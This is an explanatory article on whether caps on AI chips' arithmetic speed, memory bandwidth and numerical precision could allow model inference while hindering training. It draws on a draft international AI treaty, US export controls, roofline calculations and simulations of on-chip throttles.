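# Capping the speed, memory bandwidth and numerical precision of AI chips to allow inference but hinder training

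## What the caps are and what they are meant to separate

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) would limit AI chips so that they could still run existing models, for instance to answer a chatbot's users, but would be poorly suited to training new ones. A cap is an enforced upper limit on one of three properties: how fast the chip calculates, how fast it reads its memory, or which number formats it supports. Interest in caps comes largely from people who want governments to be able to halt the development of more powerful AI without giving up the AI that already exists. Whether caps could do that depends on how training a model differs physically from running one.

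### Training and inference

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding numbers. Many of those numbers are the model's weights, which determine its behaviour. Training changes the weights, and inference runs the finished model without changing them.

A toy model has two weights, a = 3 and b = 0.5, and receives the input 2. It multiplies 2 by a to get 6, then 6 by b to get an output of 3. This calculation is a forward pass, and inference consists of forward passes.

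Suppose the right answer was 5. Training scores the error, here by squaring −2 to get 4. The backward pass then works back along the chain to find how steeply that score would change with each weight. The slope for the output is 2 × (−2) = −4. The slope for b is −4 × 6 = −24, because b had multiplied a 6. To reach a, the calculation goes back through b (−4 × 0.5 = −2) and then multiplies by the input (−2 × 2 = −4). The weight update then moves each weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of one hundredth, b rises to 0.74 and a to 3.04. The next forward pass gives about 4.5, and the score falls from 4 to about 0.25. A real training run repeats this process many times for billions of weights.

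So training contains inference, and the rest of it is also multiplication and addition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) traces the whole difficulty of telling the two apart on a chip to this fact. They differ only in degree and pattern. Training has to keep intermediate results (the 6 above) until the backward pass needs them. When many chips share a training run, they also have to exchange their slopes, or gradients, which takes far more communication than passing finished text.

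Inference in a language model has two stages. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which mostly strains the chip's calculating units. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the chip fetches the model's weights from memory again for every token, which mostly strains the memory. Training processes long stretches of text all at once, so in this respect it is more like prefill than decode is.

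### What each cap would limit

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers. The toy forward pass took two. Nvidia's H100, the data-centre chip that policy papers tend to use as a reference point, can do 990 trillion FLOPs per second (990 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers. A speed cap would lower that rate.

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its main memory and its calculating units. It is separate from speed, and designers can trade one for the other. From Nvidia's A100 to its later B200, peak 16-bit speed grew about sevenfold while memory bandwidth grew only about fourfold, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). The chip company Groq favored bandwidth instead. Its chips replace the usual main memory with a few hundred megabytes on the chip itself, which they read at roughly 80 terabytes per second.

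Whether processing speed or memory bandwidth limits a workload depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it does for each byte it moves. Decoding for a single user has a very low intensity because the chip does only one multiplication and one addition with each weight it reads from memory. Serving many users in one pass (a larger batch size) raises the intensity because the chip reuses each weight for every user.

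Numerical precision is the number of bits used to represent each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits (FP64). AI can use 16 (BF16), 8 (FP8) or even 4 (FP4), and the shorter formats are faster and take less memory. The toy model shows why a cap on precision might seem to separate training from inference. In the usual four-bit format, the only positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Every number in the forward pass above is on that list, so inference has no rounding error. But the updated weights, 3.04 and 0.74, round back to 3 and 0.5, so a model that stored its weights in this format would learn nothing from that step.

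Real training systems have more options than the toy example, and can store their weights in a different format from the one they use for multiplication. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated precision a poor way to tell training from inference, citing a large language model that Inflection AI had trained with eight-bit numbers.

### The rule that needs enforcing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) 2026 *Summary* of that report explains that most chips that run AI can also train it, so if states ban large training runs and an operator insists that its chips are only doing inference, the other states need some way to check.

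The institute, a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI as a likely cause of human extinction, has also produced the most detailed example of such a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit any training run of more than 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers were using for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of models that predate the treaty would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many such models are already public and no one can recall them.

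Running existing models would stay legal, so verifiers would need to distinguish it from training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification. Article VII of the draft lists possible verification methods: inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, declarations of what the chips are doing, and reruns of declared work. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

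Caps offer a way to avoid that last step. The same article lets the coalition's technical body restrict FLOP/s or memory bandwidth, with the stated aim of distinguishing permitted inference from prohibited training or other prohibited workloads. The body may restrict the links between chips for much the same reason. It may also restrict numerical precision, with the stated aim of distinguishing AI from non-AI computing.

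### Two goals that are easy to confuse

Discussions of caps often conflate two aims, telling AI work from other computing and telling training from inference. AI chips also do graphics and scientific computing, so a verifier may first want to know whether a facility is doing AI at all. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could check on a regulator's behalf, starts with this question, then divides AI work into design, training, enhancement (such as fine-tuning) and deployment. The treaty uses a simpler division, in which training is any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs.

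A precision cap can separate AI from other computing without separating inference from training. For example, a weather service that wants its supercomputer exempt from AI monitoring might accept chips without short number formats, which would still run its simulations but would run AI slowly. An AI facility might instead accept chips without FP64. Article VII does not specify which formats to remove, and neither restriction separates running a chatbot from training a model. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that low precision may be more common in AI than elsewhere but does not reliably indicate inference. A precision cap could therefore achieve the treaty's aim without stopping training, but anyone hoping to use it against training would need separate evidence that it works.

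### Forcing a difference or spotting one

The treaty refers to restrictions that "distinguish" inference from training, which covers two methods, enforcement and detection. Enforcement makes the forbidden activity slow or impossible, without anyone needing to know what the chip is running. Detection leaves the chip at full speed while a verifier infers the workload from telemetry such as power draw or memory use. A cap is a form of enforcement, and it burdens every user of the chip, including those who obey the rules. Detection avoids that burden, but it depends on the operator not disguising its work and on someone acting when a violation is detected. Scher and Thiergart think that an operator could often disguise training as inference by accepting something like a 20% loss of efficiency, which a government could easily tolerate.

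*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes circuits that slow a chip on command. It leaves open what would trigger the slowdown, which might be a classifier on the chip or a cryptographically signed message from a trusted authority.

How well a cap separates inference from training also depends on whether it is static or dynamic. A static cap is fixed when the chip is made or sold. It must always leave enough capacity for the most demanding inference that the rules allow, and training can use that capacity too. A dynamic cap can tighten or loosen while the chip runs, so it could in principle follow what the operator has declared, but it needs a control channel that the operator cannot forge or block. Ma and Forzani want dynamic control in order to slow an AI system that misbehaves while it is running. Their throttles are meant to hurt inference,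 and their simulations cover only inference workloads. The simulations are evidence that a chip can be slowed selectively, but not that training can be singled out.

### Speed and total

A cap on FLOP/s makes a training run take longer, but it does not limit the total number of operations (FLOP), which is what the treaty's thresholds count. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working with eight-bit numbers at half their peak speed, would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years. If a cap cut each chip's speed to a tenth, those times would become 73 days and 20 years. An operator with ten times as many chips, and good enough links between them, would get back to the original times. How much a speed cap delays training therefore depends on how many chips the operator has and how well they work together.

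A cap on total FLOP has the opposite weakness. The same 16 chips would also perform 10^24 operations if they only answered users' questions at the same rate for two years, which would break no rule. A count of total operations cannot be used to distinguish this from a prohibited run. It does set an upper bound on the size of any single workload, since none can have used more computing than the customer used altogether. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this compute accounting and recommends it even where the workload is unknown.

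The treaty counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an operator could not halve its total by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### Where the proposals come from

The oldest of these caps are in American export rules. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began to restrict sales of high-performance AI chips to China (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) examines sanctions that limit "total processing performance", device bandwidth (the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) and performance per unit of chip area. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its numbers, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving its precision gets the same score. The sanctions restrict memory bandwidth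 only for memory packages sold separately, when it exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. These rules control who may buy which hardware, and were not written to let a buyer run models but not train them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses the phrase "compute caps", but for physical limits on the links between chips, meant to stop anyone from assembling a cluster large enough for a dangerous training run. Scher and Thiergart took up the same idea later that year in a broad survey of how rival states, each able to cheat, might check on one another. The survey covers three tasks: finding the chips, showing that known chips are not part of a large training run, and confirming that tests of a model are genuine. For the second, they would first set aside hardware incapable of a large run, then account for enough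 of the remaining chip-hours to rule one out.

Caps would increase the number of chips that a verifier can set aside. Scher and Thiergart hope for chips that run models well but train them very badly. They estimate that developing such chips would take one to four years, and have medium confidence that it can be done. They think some chips already sold for inference do not qualify, because they could be used for training without much effort. They are more optimistic about limits on network links, which existing networking equipment could probably provide. Their survey treats speed, power draw and precision mainly as signals for a verifier to read.

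Later work has not combined the caps on speed, memory bandwidth and precision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. The list includes counting FLOP on the chip, limiting links, and slowing a chip whose licence has lapsed, but not capping memory bandwidth or number formats. Ma and Forzani supply circuits for part of a chip's memory system but do not address precision.

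Of the documents here, only the treaty draft lists all three caps together, as powers that a future technical body "may" use. It doesn't propose values for the caps or a circuit to impose them. Its explanatory notes, which also appear on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, give a technical reason only for limiting the links between chips, which is that training with the algorithms of 2025 needed much more bandwidth between chips than inference did. There is no known detailed design that combines caps on speed, memory bandwidth and precision.

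## What arithmetic predicts each cap would do

A chip's published peak speed and memory bandwidth can be used to estimate roughly how a cap on either would affect training and inference. The usual tool is the roofline model, which Williams, Waterman and Patterson proposed in *Roofline* (2008) to help programmers find what was slowing their code.

### The roofline model

A chip has to move a workload's data and do its arithmetic. Moving the data takes at least the number of bytes divided by the memory bandwidth. The arithmetic takes at least the number of FLOP divided by the peak speed. A chip can do both at once, so the whole job takes about as long as the slower of the two:

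time = max(bytes ÷ bandwidth, FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s)

Dividing the workload's FLOP by this time gives the speed that the chip can reach. Since arithmetic intensity is FLOP per byte, the result is:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Plotted against intensity, this formula rises in a straight line and then goes flat. Workloads on the slope are memory-bound: faster memory would speed them up, but faster arithmetic would not. Workloads on the flat part are compute-bound, and only faster arithmetic would speed them up. The slope meets the flat part at the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth.

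Williams and colleagues compared two generations of an AMD processor that had the same memory bandwidth. The newer one had slightly more than four times the peak speed, which raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte, but programs with an intensity below 1 gained nothing. A cap on FLOP/s does the reverse. It lowers the peak speed and the ridge point, and workloads with an intensity below the new ridge point lose nothing.

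*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts decode for a single user at one to two FLOP per byte, far below the ridge point. Batching raises that ratio. Prefill and training process many tokens together, which puts them near the ridge point or beyond it, and training can be far beyond it. *Set Block Decoding is a Language Model Inference Accelerator* (2025) counts the memory traffic of a matrix multiplication as reading two matrices and writing a third. By that count, multiplying two square matrices of 16-bit numbers, each 8,192 numbers wide, a plausible size for a large model, takes about 2,700 FLOP per byte, compared with the 295 an H100 needs to run at full speed.

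The formula gives the best possible time, and real chips take longer. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports measurements of single-user decode on four Nvidia chips with bandwidths from 0.3 to 3.35 TB/s. On the fast chips, decode was memory-bound but still ran slower than the bandwidth would allow. A mild bandwidth cap might therefore slow single-user decode less than the formula predicts.

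### The same model on two chips

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules, has much slower arithmetic than the H100 but slightly faster memory, so it makes a good stand-in for a chip with a FLOP/s cap. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) gives its 16-bit speed as 148 TFLOP/s and its bandwidth as 4.0 TB/s, and Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* has the same figures. Nvidia lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H100, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut for models in which many weights are zero. Without sparsity, the speed is half as high, or 989 TFLOP/s, according to an Nvidia datasheet (2024). The H100's bandwidth is 3.35 TB/s.

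Suppose a model has 70 billion 8-bit weights, which fill 70 gigabytes, and the chip does its arithmetic at the 16-bit rate. The estimate ignores the KV cache, the stored record of each conversation, which also uses memory and bandwidth.

To generate one more token for every user in a batch, the chip reads all 70 gigabytes of weights once, which takes 21 milliseconds (ms) on the H100 and 17.5 ms on the H20. It also performs two FLOP per weight for each user, or 140 billion FLOP, which takes 0.14 ms on the H100 and 0.95 ms on the H20. With 16 users, the arithmetic takes 2.3 ms on the H100 and 15 ms on the H20. Reading the weights still takes longer on both chips, so the H20 is slightly faster. The H20 becomes compute-bound, meaning the arithmetic takes longer than the reading, at 19 users, and the H100 at 148. With 256 users, the H100 takes 36 ms and the H20 takes 242 ms.

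Training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes two of these to the forward pass and about four to the backward pass. Training the 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. If 10,000 chips each reach 40% of their peak speed, the run lasts 18 days on H100s and 123 days on H20s.

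The last column of the table adds a hypothetical H100 with its bandwidth capped at 0.5 TB/s.

| | H100 | H20 | H100 with a bandwidth cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed | 989 TFLOP/s | 148 TFLOP/s | 989 TFLOP/s |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 0.5 TB/s |
| Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | 295 | 37 | 1,978 |
| Decode, 16 users | 21 ms | 17.5 ms | 140 ms |
| Decode, 256 users | 36 ms | 242 ms | 140 ms |
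| Prefill, 4,096-token prompt | 0.58 s | 3.9 s | 0.58 s |
| Training, 10,000 chips | 18 days | 123 days | 18 days |

The 40% utilisation figure is the least certain number here. *Apertus* (2025) describes a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developers estimate that such a run takes about 90 days on 4,096 Nvidia chips. If those chips have the H100's peak speed, the run would take 48 days at 40% utilisation, so 90 days implies about 21%, including overheads. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also gives 21%, for a run on Nvidia's newer B300, while *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% on H100s. As utilisation falls from 56% to 21%, the example run's duration rises from 13 to 35 days on H100s and from 88 to 235 days on H20s.

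The two chips may also differ in utilisation, since a chip with slower arithmetic is easier to keep supplied with data. *The H20 Problem*, a policy paper from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gives a possible range of 40% to 90% for H20s but describes the low end as more realistic. At 90%, the H20 run would take 55 days.

### The caps pull in opposite directions

In the example, moving from the H100 to the H20 slows training, prefill and large-batch decode by a factor of 6.7 and slightly speeds up small-batch decode. Capping the bandwidth instead makes users in a small batch wait almost seven times as long for each token, while training still takes 18 days.

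By the estimate for square matrices above, a bandwidth cap would not slow training's main calculations until it fell below 0.36 TB/s, about a ninth of the H100's bandwidth. Real training would slow down at a somewhat higher cap because some of its steps, such as the weight update, do little arithmetic for each byte. But programmers can raise a workload's intensity by making better use of the small, fast memory next to the calculating units, as Williams and colleagues advise, and an operator under a bandwidth cap would have a strong reason to do so.

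Measurements of prefill support the estimate, because prefill, like training, relies on large matrix multiplications that do not need much memory bandwidth. *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026) found that prefill of 4,096 tokens left about 97% of an A100's memory bandwidth idle. It also found that four Tenstorrent cards, which use the cheaper type of memory found in graphics cards, kept up with an A100 on prefill. Nvidia has announced a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX. According to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026), it uses cheaper memory and leaves decode to chips with high bandwidth. Manufacturers thus save money by leaving out bandwidth that prefill does not need.

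A bandwidth cap on its own would mostly hinder the inference that the draft treaty permits, although the treaty offers either cap as a way to hold back training. It makes more sense for a government that wants to limit inference. For that purpose, IFP's paper proposes adding memory bandwidth to the criteria in US export controls, because limits on speed had still allowed the H20 to be sold.

IFP describes the H20 as 20% faster than the H100 at inference. The H20's memory bandwidth is also about 20% higher (4.0 TB/s versus 3.35 TB/s), so the figure fits small-batch decode, where bandwidth limits speed. For long prompts or large batches, the H20 should be several times slower than the H100.

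### Looking for a ratio that blocks only training

A bandwidth cap barely slows training, so the remaining option is a chip with a low ratio of FLOP/s to memory bandwidth. No ratio makes training impractical while keeping all inference cheap, but a low one can avoid slowing decode when the chip serves only a few users at a time.

A cap on arithmetic speed would probably do little to slow inference in small batches. *LIMINAL* (2025), a modelling study of decode, found that small batches use at most 1% of a chip's capacity for matrix arithmetic. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), from a group that develops open-source software for running models, compares a version of the H20 with Nvidia's B300. The B300 had 1.67 times the memory bandwidth and, in the number formats each chip used, about 46 times the peak speed. It generated text for a single user only 1.42 times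 as fast, at 384 tokens per second against 271.

Suppose a regulator capped the H100 at 1% of its speed. A single user of the 70-billion-parameter model would still get a token every 21 ms, and the example training run would take five years. But the user would wait almost a minute for the model to read a 4,096-token prompt. The chip could also produce no more than 71 tokens per second across all its users, compared with about 7,000 without the cap.

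Operators lower the cost of inference by increasing the batch size, the number of users served at once, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H100 produces about 770 tokens per second with 16 users and nine times that with 148. The H20 produces at most about 1,060 tokens per second at any batch size. If each chip runs at its most efficient batch size, a token therefore takes 6.7 times as much chip time on the H20, the same slowdown as in training.

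Measured penalties are smaller, though still large. Zhang and colleagues served DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, at 16,500 input tokens and 5,700 output tokens per second on each server of eight H20s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 for each server of eight H100s. The H100s were 3.2 times faster at prefill and 3.9 times faster at decode, although their prompts were shorter and the software differed. The H20's output also leveled off as the model predicts, rising only 6% when Zhang and colleagues went from 32 to 48 users per chip.

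The example leaves out several features of modern inference that could change this picture.

Each user has a separate KV cache, so a larger batch does not reduce the cache reads per user. Long conversations can therefore keep decode limited by memory bandwidth even in large batches, in which case a FLOP/s cap would slow it less. In *LIMINAL*, the designs with ordinary memory became compute-bound when they served DeepSeek-V3 in large batches with short contexts, but less so as the contexts grew.

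The effect of a cap also depends on how the model processes its cache. Meng and Pan calculate in *GQLA* (2026) that DeepSeek's method does about 242 FLOP for each byte of cache it reads. The H800, a close relative of the H100, has a ridge point above that, but the ridge point of the H20-3e, an H20 with faster memory, is only 31, so this part of decode is compute-bound on a single H20-3e even for one user. Meng and Pan designed a variant that can also run at 16 FLOP per byte. On eight H20-3e chips it produced 22% to 35% more output, partly because its cache is easier to divide among chips. The DeepSeek model they converted kept its average score on eight tests but became worse at predicting text. Developers can thus adapt a model to slow arithmetic and recover part of the performance lost to a cap.

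A cap on FLOP/s slows prefill as much as it slows training, which matters for any service that handles long prompts, such as whole documents or code repositories. Using more chips can make up for this. In LMSYS's tests, four servers with a total of 32 H20s read a million-token prompt in 43.7 seconds. Many operators already use separate chips for prefill and decode, so a regulator could cap only the decode chips. But the uncapped prefill chips would have the fast arithmetic that training needs.

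**Speculative decoding** uses a quick method to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks in one pass. This uses spare arithmetic capacity to reduce memory reads, and a FLOP/s cap removes that spare capacity. Checking four tokens for each of 16 users takes as much arithmetic as serving 64 users. The H100 can still do this in 21 ms, but the H20 takes 61 ms. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, four-token drafts yielded about three usable tokens per pass. At that rate, ignoring drafting time, the H100 gives each user a token every 7 ms. The H20 does best with two-token drafts, at about 16 ms per token. At this batch size, the H20 is slightly faster than the H100 without speculative decoding but less than half as fast with it.

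Zhang and colleagues saw the same effect in tests on the H20. Longer drafts raised the chip's output by 21% with one user per chip and lowered it by 18% with 32 users.

**Mixture-of-experts models** use only some of their weights for each token. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes Ling-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group that has 290 billion weights and uses 28.8 billion for each token. In a large batch, different tokens need different weights, so the chips still read nearly all the weights but do only a tenth of the arithmetic they would if every token used every weight. Under the worked example's assumptions, a group of H20s serving Ling-Plus would stay memory-bound up to about 190 users instead of 19.

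A mixture-of-experts design helps inference under a cap, but it also helps training. A cluster of 10,000 H20s could train a 290-billion-weight model of this kind on 15 trillion tokens in 51 days, compared with 510 days if the model used all its weights for every token. The gain for inference is also limited. Zhang and colleagues found that 16 H20s were compute-bound when serving DeepSeek-R1, another mixture-of-experts model, to about 500 users.

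A chip that ran models cheaply but trained them badly would therefore need some handicap other than slow arithmetic. Scher and Thiergart suggest, for example, that some existing inference chips may be unfit for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order.

### A price in chips or time

Since a speed cap does not limit total FLOP, an operator can pay for it in chips or in time. The length of a training run is:

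time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation)

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses the same relation to calculate how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need to train a national model. In the example above, the operator could train for 123 days on 10,000 H20s, or buy 67,000 and finish in 18 days if the larger group worked together as efficiently as the smaller one.

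Clusters of that size exist. The largest one recorded in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) had 200,000 chips in March 2025, and its hardware cost $7 billion. The number of chips in the leading systems had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. At that rate, four years would make up for a cap as severe as the H20's. The extra chips would need more electricity and more links between them, which would add to the cost.

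The cost of training on capped chips depends partly on the price of the chips. *Every FLOP Counts* gives hourly prices for the chips that Ant Group used. One with a peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s cost 27.5 yuan, and one with 147 TFLOP/s, nearly the same as the H20, cost 5.64 yuan. The slow chip was therefore only 38% more expensive for the same amount of peak computing. But Ant Group, which pretrained Ling-Plus on five kinds of hardware, estimates that a trillion tokens cost less on a lower-specification system, about 5.1 million yuan compared with 6.35 million on the fast chips. By the six-FLOP rule, the full run of 9 trillion tokens took about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the draft treaty's limit.

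These prices come from a market where slow chips had to compete with fast ones. If every chip were capped, buyers would have no faster alternative, and a capped chip that cost as much to make as an uncapped one might not sell for much less. Training could then cost several times as much. That would deter some companies, but perhaps not a government that considered the model vital.

IFP gives the Chinese company Tencent as an example of an operator that may have accepted a longer training run. It thinks Tencent probably used H20s to train its Hunyuan-Large model, which took a reported 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. IFP calculates that the run would have lasted four to nine months on fewer than 2,700 H20s, the number at which US rules would class the cluster as a supercomputer. The evidence is indirect, because Tencent's published code mentions H20s but the accompanying instructions cover only fine-tuning.

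A speed cap limits the total computation used for training only if something else limits the number of chips and how long they run. Even then, it can be useful mainly because it gives inspectors more time. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, while 1,000 H20s would need more than six months.

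## Simulations of slowing a chip while it runs

Roofline arithmetic describes a chip with two numbers, its peak speed and its memory bandwidth. Real chips also have layers of small, fast memory between the calculating units and the main memory, and slowing one of those layers can hurt some workloads far more than others. Ma and Forzani, with two colleagues at Princeton University, simulated the effect of such slowdowns on language-model inference. Lawmakers have shown some interest in slowing chips. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, a US bill called the Chip Security Act would have the Departments of Commerce and Defense assess tools such as "functionality throttling", which could become mandatory within two years.

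### The simulated chip

An AI chip has many cores, each with a small store, called shared memory, for the numbers it is working on. An on-chip network connects the cores to a larger L2 cache, which they all share. This cache keeps copies of recently used data so that the cores do not have to fetch them from main memory again.

Ma and Forzani modelled Nvidia's A100 in Accel-Sim, which simulates a chip one clock cycle at a time. They ran kernels (small programs for the chip) from Nvidia's optimised CUTLASS library. The kernels did matrix multiplications and attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, at the sizes used in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B.

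The simulations focused on two multiplications, a prefill kernel that processes 4,096 tokens together and a decode kernel that processes 128, one new token for each of 128 users. They cut each resource in steps to one eighth of its normal level, or raised each delay to eight times normal, and measured how much each kernel slowed.

### Four throttles and how they would work

From ten candidates they selected four controls, all adapted from circuits that processors already use for other purposes.

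- **L2 cache size.** Each piece of data can sit in any of 16 slots, called ways. The throttle closes some of the ways to new data. Intel has a similar feature that stops one program from crowding another out of the cache.
- **L2 latency.** A buffer holds each request for a set number of cycles, up to 1,600, before passing it to the cache.
- **L2 bandwidth.** A counter allows each section of the cache to send at most one reply every few cycles.
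- **Shared-memory access rate.** A core can normally reach 32 banks of its shared memory in the same cycle. The throttle makes groups of banks take turns, so that at the deepest setting only four can respond.

The throttles need very little extra hardware, which Ma and Forzani count in flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. The cache-size throttle needs 5,120 for eight settings (16 ways × 8 settings × 40 sections of cache), the bandwidth throttle 10,400 and the latency throttle 10,680. The shared-memory throttle needs no flip-flops, only some extra logic.

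The figure for latency may be too low because it is based on each section of the cache holding only one waiting request. Later requests would queue behind that one, so the throttle would limit bandwidth as well as add delay. Adding delay without limiting bandwidth would require room for many requests.

### Effects on prefill and decode

The table gives the share of speed that each kernel lost at the deepest cut. A kernel that loses 80% of its speed takes five times as long.

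| Resource cut to one eighth, or delay raised eightfold | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 latency | 3% | 80% |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared-memory access rate | 63% | 17% |
| Main-memory bandwidth | 34% | 51% |
| Main-memory latency | 12% | 36% |
| Clock of the on-chip network | 87% | 59% |
| Clock of the L2 cache | 70% | 30% |
| Clock of the main memory | 60% | 68% |

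Cache size matters to prefill because many cores need the same data at about the same time. A small cache discards the data before all of them have used it, so the rest have to fetch it from main memory. In decode, the chip mostly reads each weight once per pass, so caching helps little. Latency matters more in decode, because a core has few other calculations to do while it waits for data, whereas in prefill it has plenty.

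Prefill keeps most of its speed until a deep cut shrinks the cache past a threshold. *SPAD* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2025), another simulation study from Princeton, likewise found that about 30 megabytes of L2 cache is enough for inference, compared with the 50 megabytes on an H100.

Capping main-memory bandwidth slowed decode more than prefill, which supports the arithmetic, but it slowed decode surprisingly little. With an eighth of the bandwidth, the decode kernel took only twice as long, whereas a kernel that had been using all of the bandwidth would have taken eight times as long. The decode kernel was therefore using at most about a quarter of the bandwidth before the cap, so latency probably limited it more than bandwidth did. That would help explain why added L2 latency slowed it so much. Decode software that kept more memory requests in flight might be slowed less by added latency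 and more by a bandwidth cap.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Accel-Sim with four real Nvidia chips in *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation*. They found an average error of 32%, and 34% on language-model operations. They reduced these errors to 22% and 24% by adding details of the real caches, which they worked out from thousands of timing measurements. Errors of that size are unlikely to account for a fivefold slowdown, but they make it unsafe to read much into the difference between a 3% loss and a 17% loss.

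The results may also not carry over exactly to newer chips. Pan, An and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era*, scaled up an older version of Accel-Sim to resemble an H100. The simulated running times for matrix multiplications were off by 46%, largely because the simulator could not model the H100's new circuits for moving data. Ma and Forzani expect the same trends on newer chips, which still depend on caches and shared memory, but say the exact sensitivities and the ranking of the throttles may change.

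### Response time and combined cuts

Each throttle changes its setting in a single cycle, and the simulated chip settles into its new speed soon afterwards. With the deepest cut in shared-memory access, prefill settled within about 5,000 cycles. After a cut in L2 bandwidth, settling took 5,000 to 7,000 cycles.

Cutting the cache size took about 80,000 cycles to take effect, because data in the closed ways stays readable until the program moves on to other data. It also produced the least steady speed. At the A100's clock rate of 1,410 MHz, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, about a thousand times too long. Even 50 milliseconds would be short compared with most language-model work.

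Ma and Forzani could not show the settling time in the same way for decode under added L2 latency. The chip kept issuing instructions at a similar rate, and the lost time appeared at the end of the run as a long wait for the last few instructions.

They also applied the cuts in pairs, each set to roughly halve the speed on its own. If the two cuts acted independently, a quarter of the original speed would remain. Most pairs left more than that, since the second cut adds little once the first has become the bottleneck. A few pairs left less. In prefill, a smaller cache sends more requests to main memory, so slowing main memory as well has a larger effect. In decode, a slower memory clock and a narrower path to memory also reinforced each other, and both reduce main-memory bandwidth. The paper's scoring formula, taken literally, gives a negative score to pairs that reinforce each other, but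 its text says they score positive. The explanation for prefill is plausible despite this inconsistency.

### From single kernels to whole models

To estimate the effect on a whole model, Ma and Forzani added up the simulated times of the main matrix multiplications and attention in each of the three models. They assumed a 4,096-token prompt for prefill, and a batch of 128 users with an average of 2,048 tokens of context for decode. The totals, which leave out the smaller operations in between, followed the same pattern as the two selected kernels. For the longest prefill kernels, they simulated the first two billion instructions and extrapolated, which they found accurate to within 5%.

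Added L2 latency slowed decode attention far less than it slowed decode's matrix multiplications, because main-memory bandwidth already limited attention. Attention took up only a small part of the time in these tests, but its running time grew in proportion to context length, so the latency throttle would probably slow decode by a smaller percentage in very long conversations.

Which throttle is most effective also depends on the batch size. In runs with 128 to 4,096 tokens per pass, the latency throttle was the strongest at the low end and the other three were stronger at the high end, with the crossover between about 512 and 1,024 tokens. Operators often mix prefill and decode in one pass, and the effect of each throttle on such a pass would depend on its total number of tokens.

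Ma and Forzani think software could do little to get round the throttles, because the kernels they used already divide up their work to suit the hardware. But they report no runs with kernels redesigned for a throttled chip, so a determined programmer might face smaller losses than those in the table.

### What other users would lose

Ma and Forzani tried the throttles on six ordinary programs from Nvidia's code samples, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The programs slowed much less than the language-model kernels did. The clear exception was FDTD3d, a scientific program that uses shared memory heavily and slowed down when the throttle restricted that memory.

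Disabling some of the chip's cores, the closest thing in the study to a cap on FLOP/s, slowed nearly all of the programs along with prefill, which is one reason the team decided against throttling the calculating units. A more precise cut, such as slowing only the matrix multiplication units, is possible in principle but would require redesigning the inside of the core. The memory throttles leave the calculating units alone and reuse familiar circuits.

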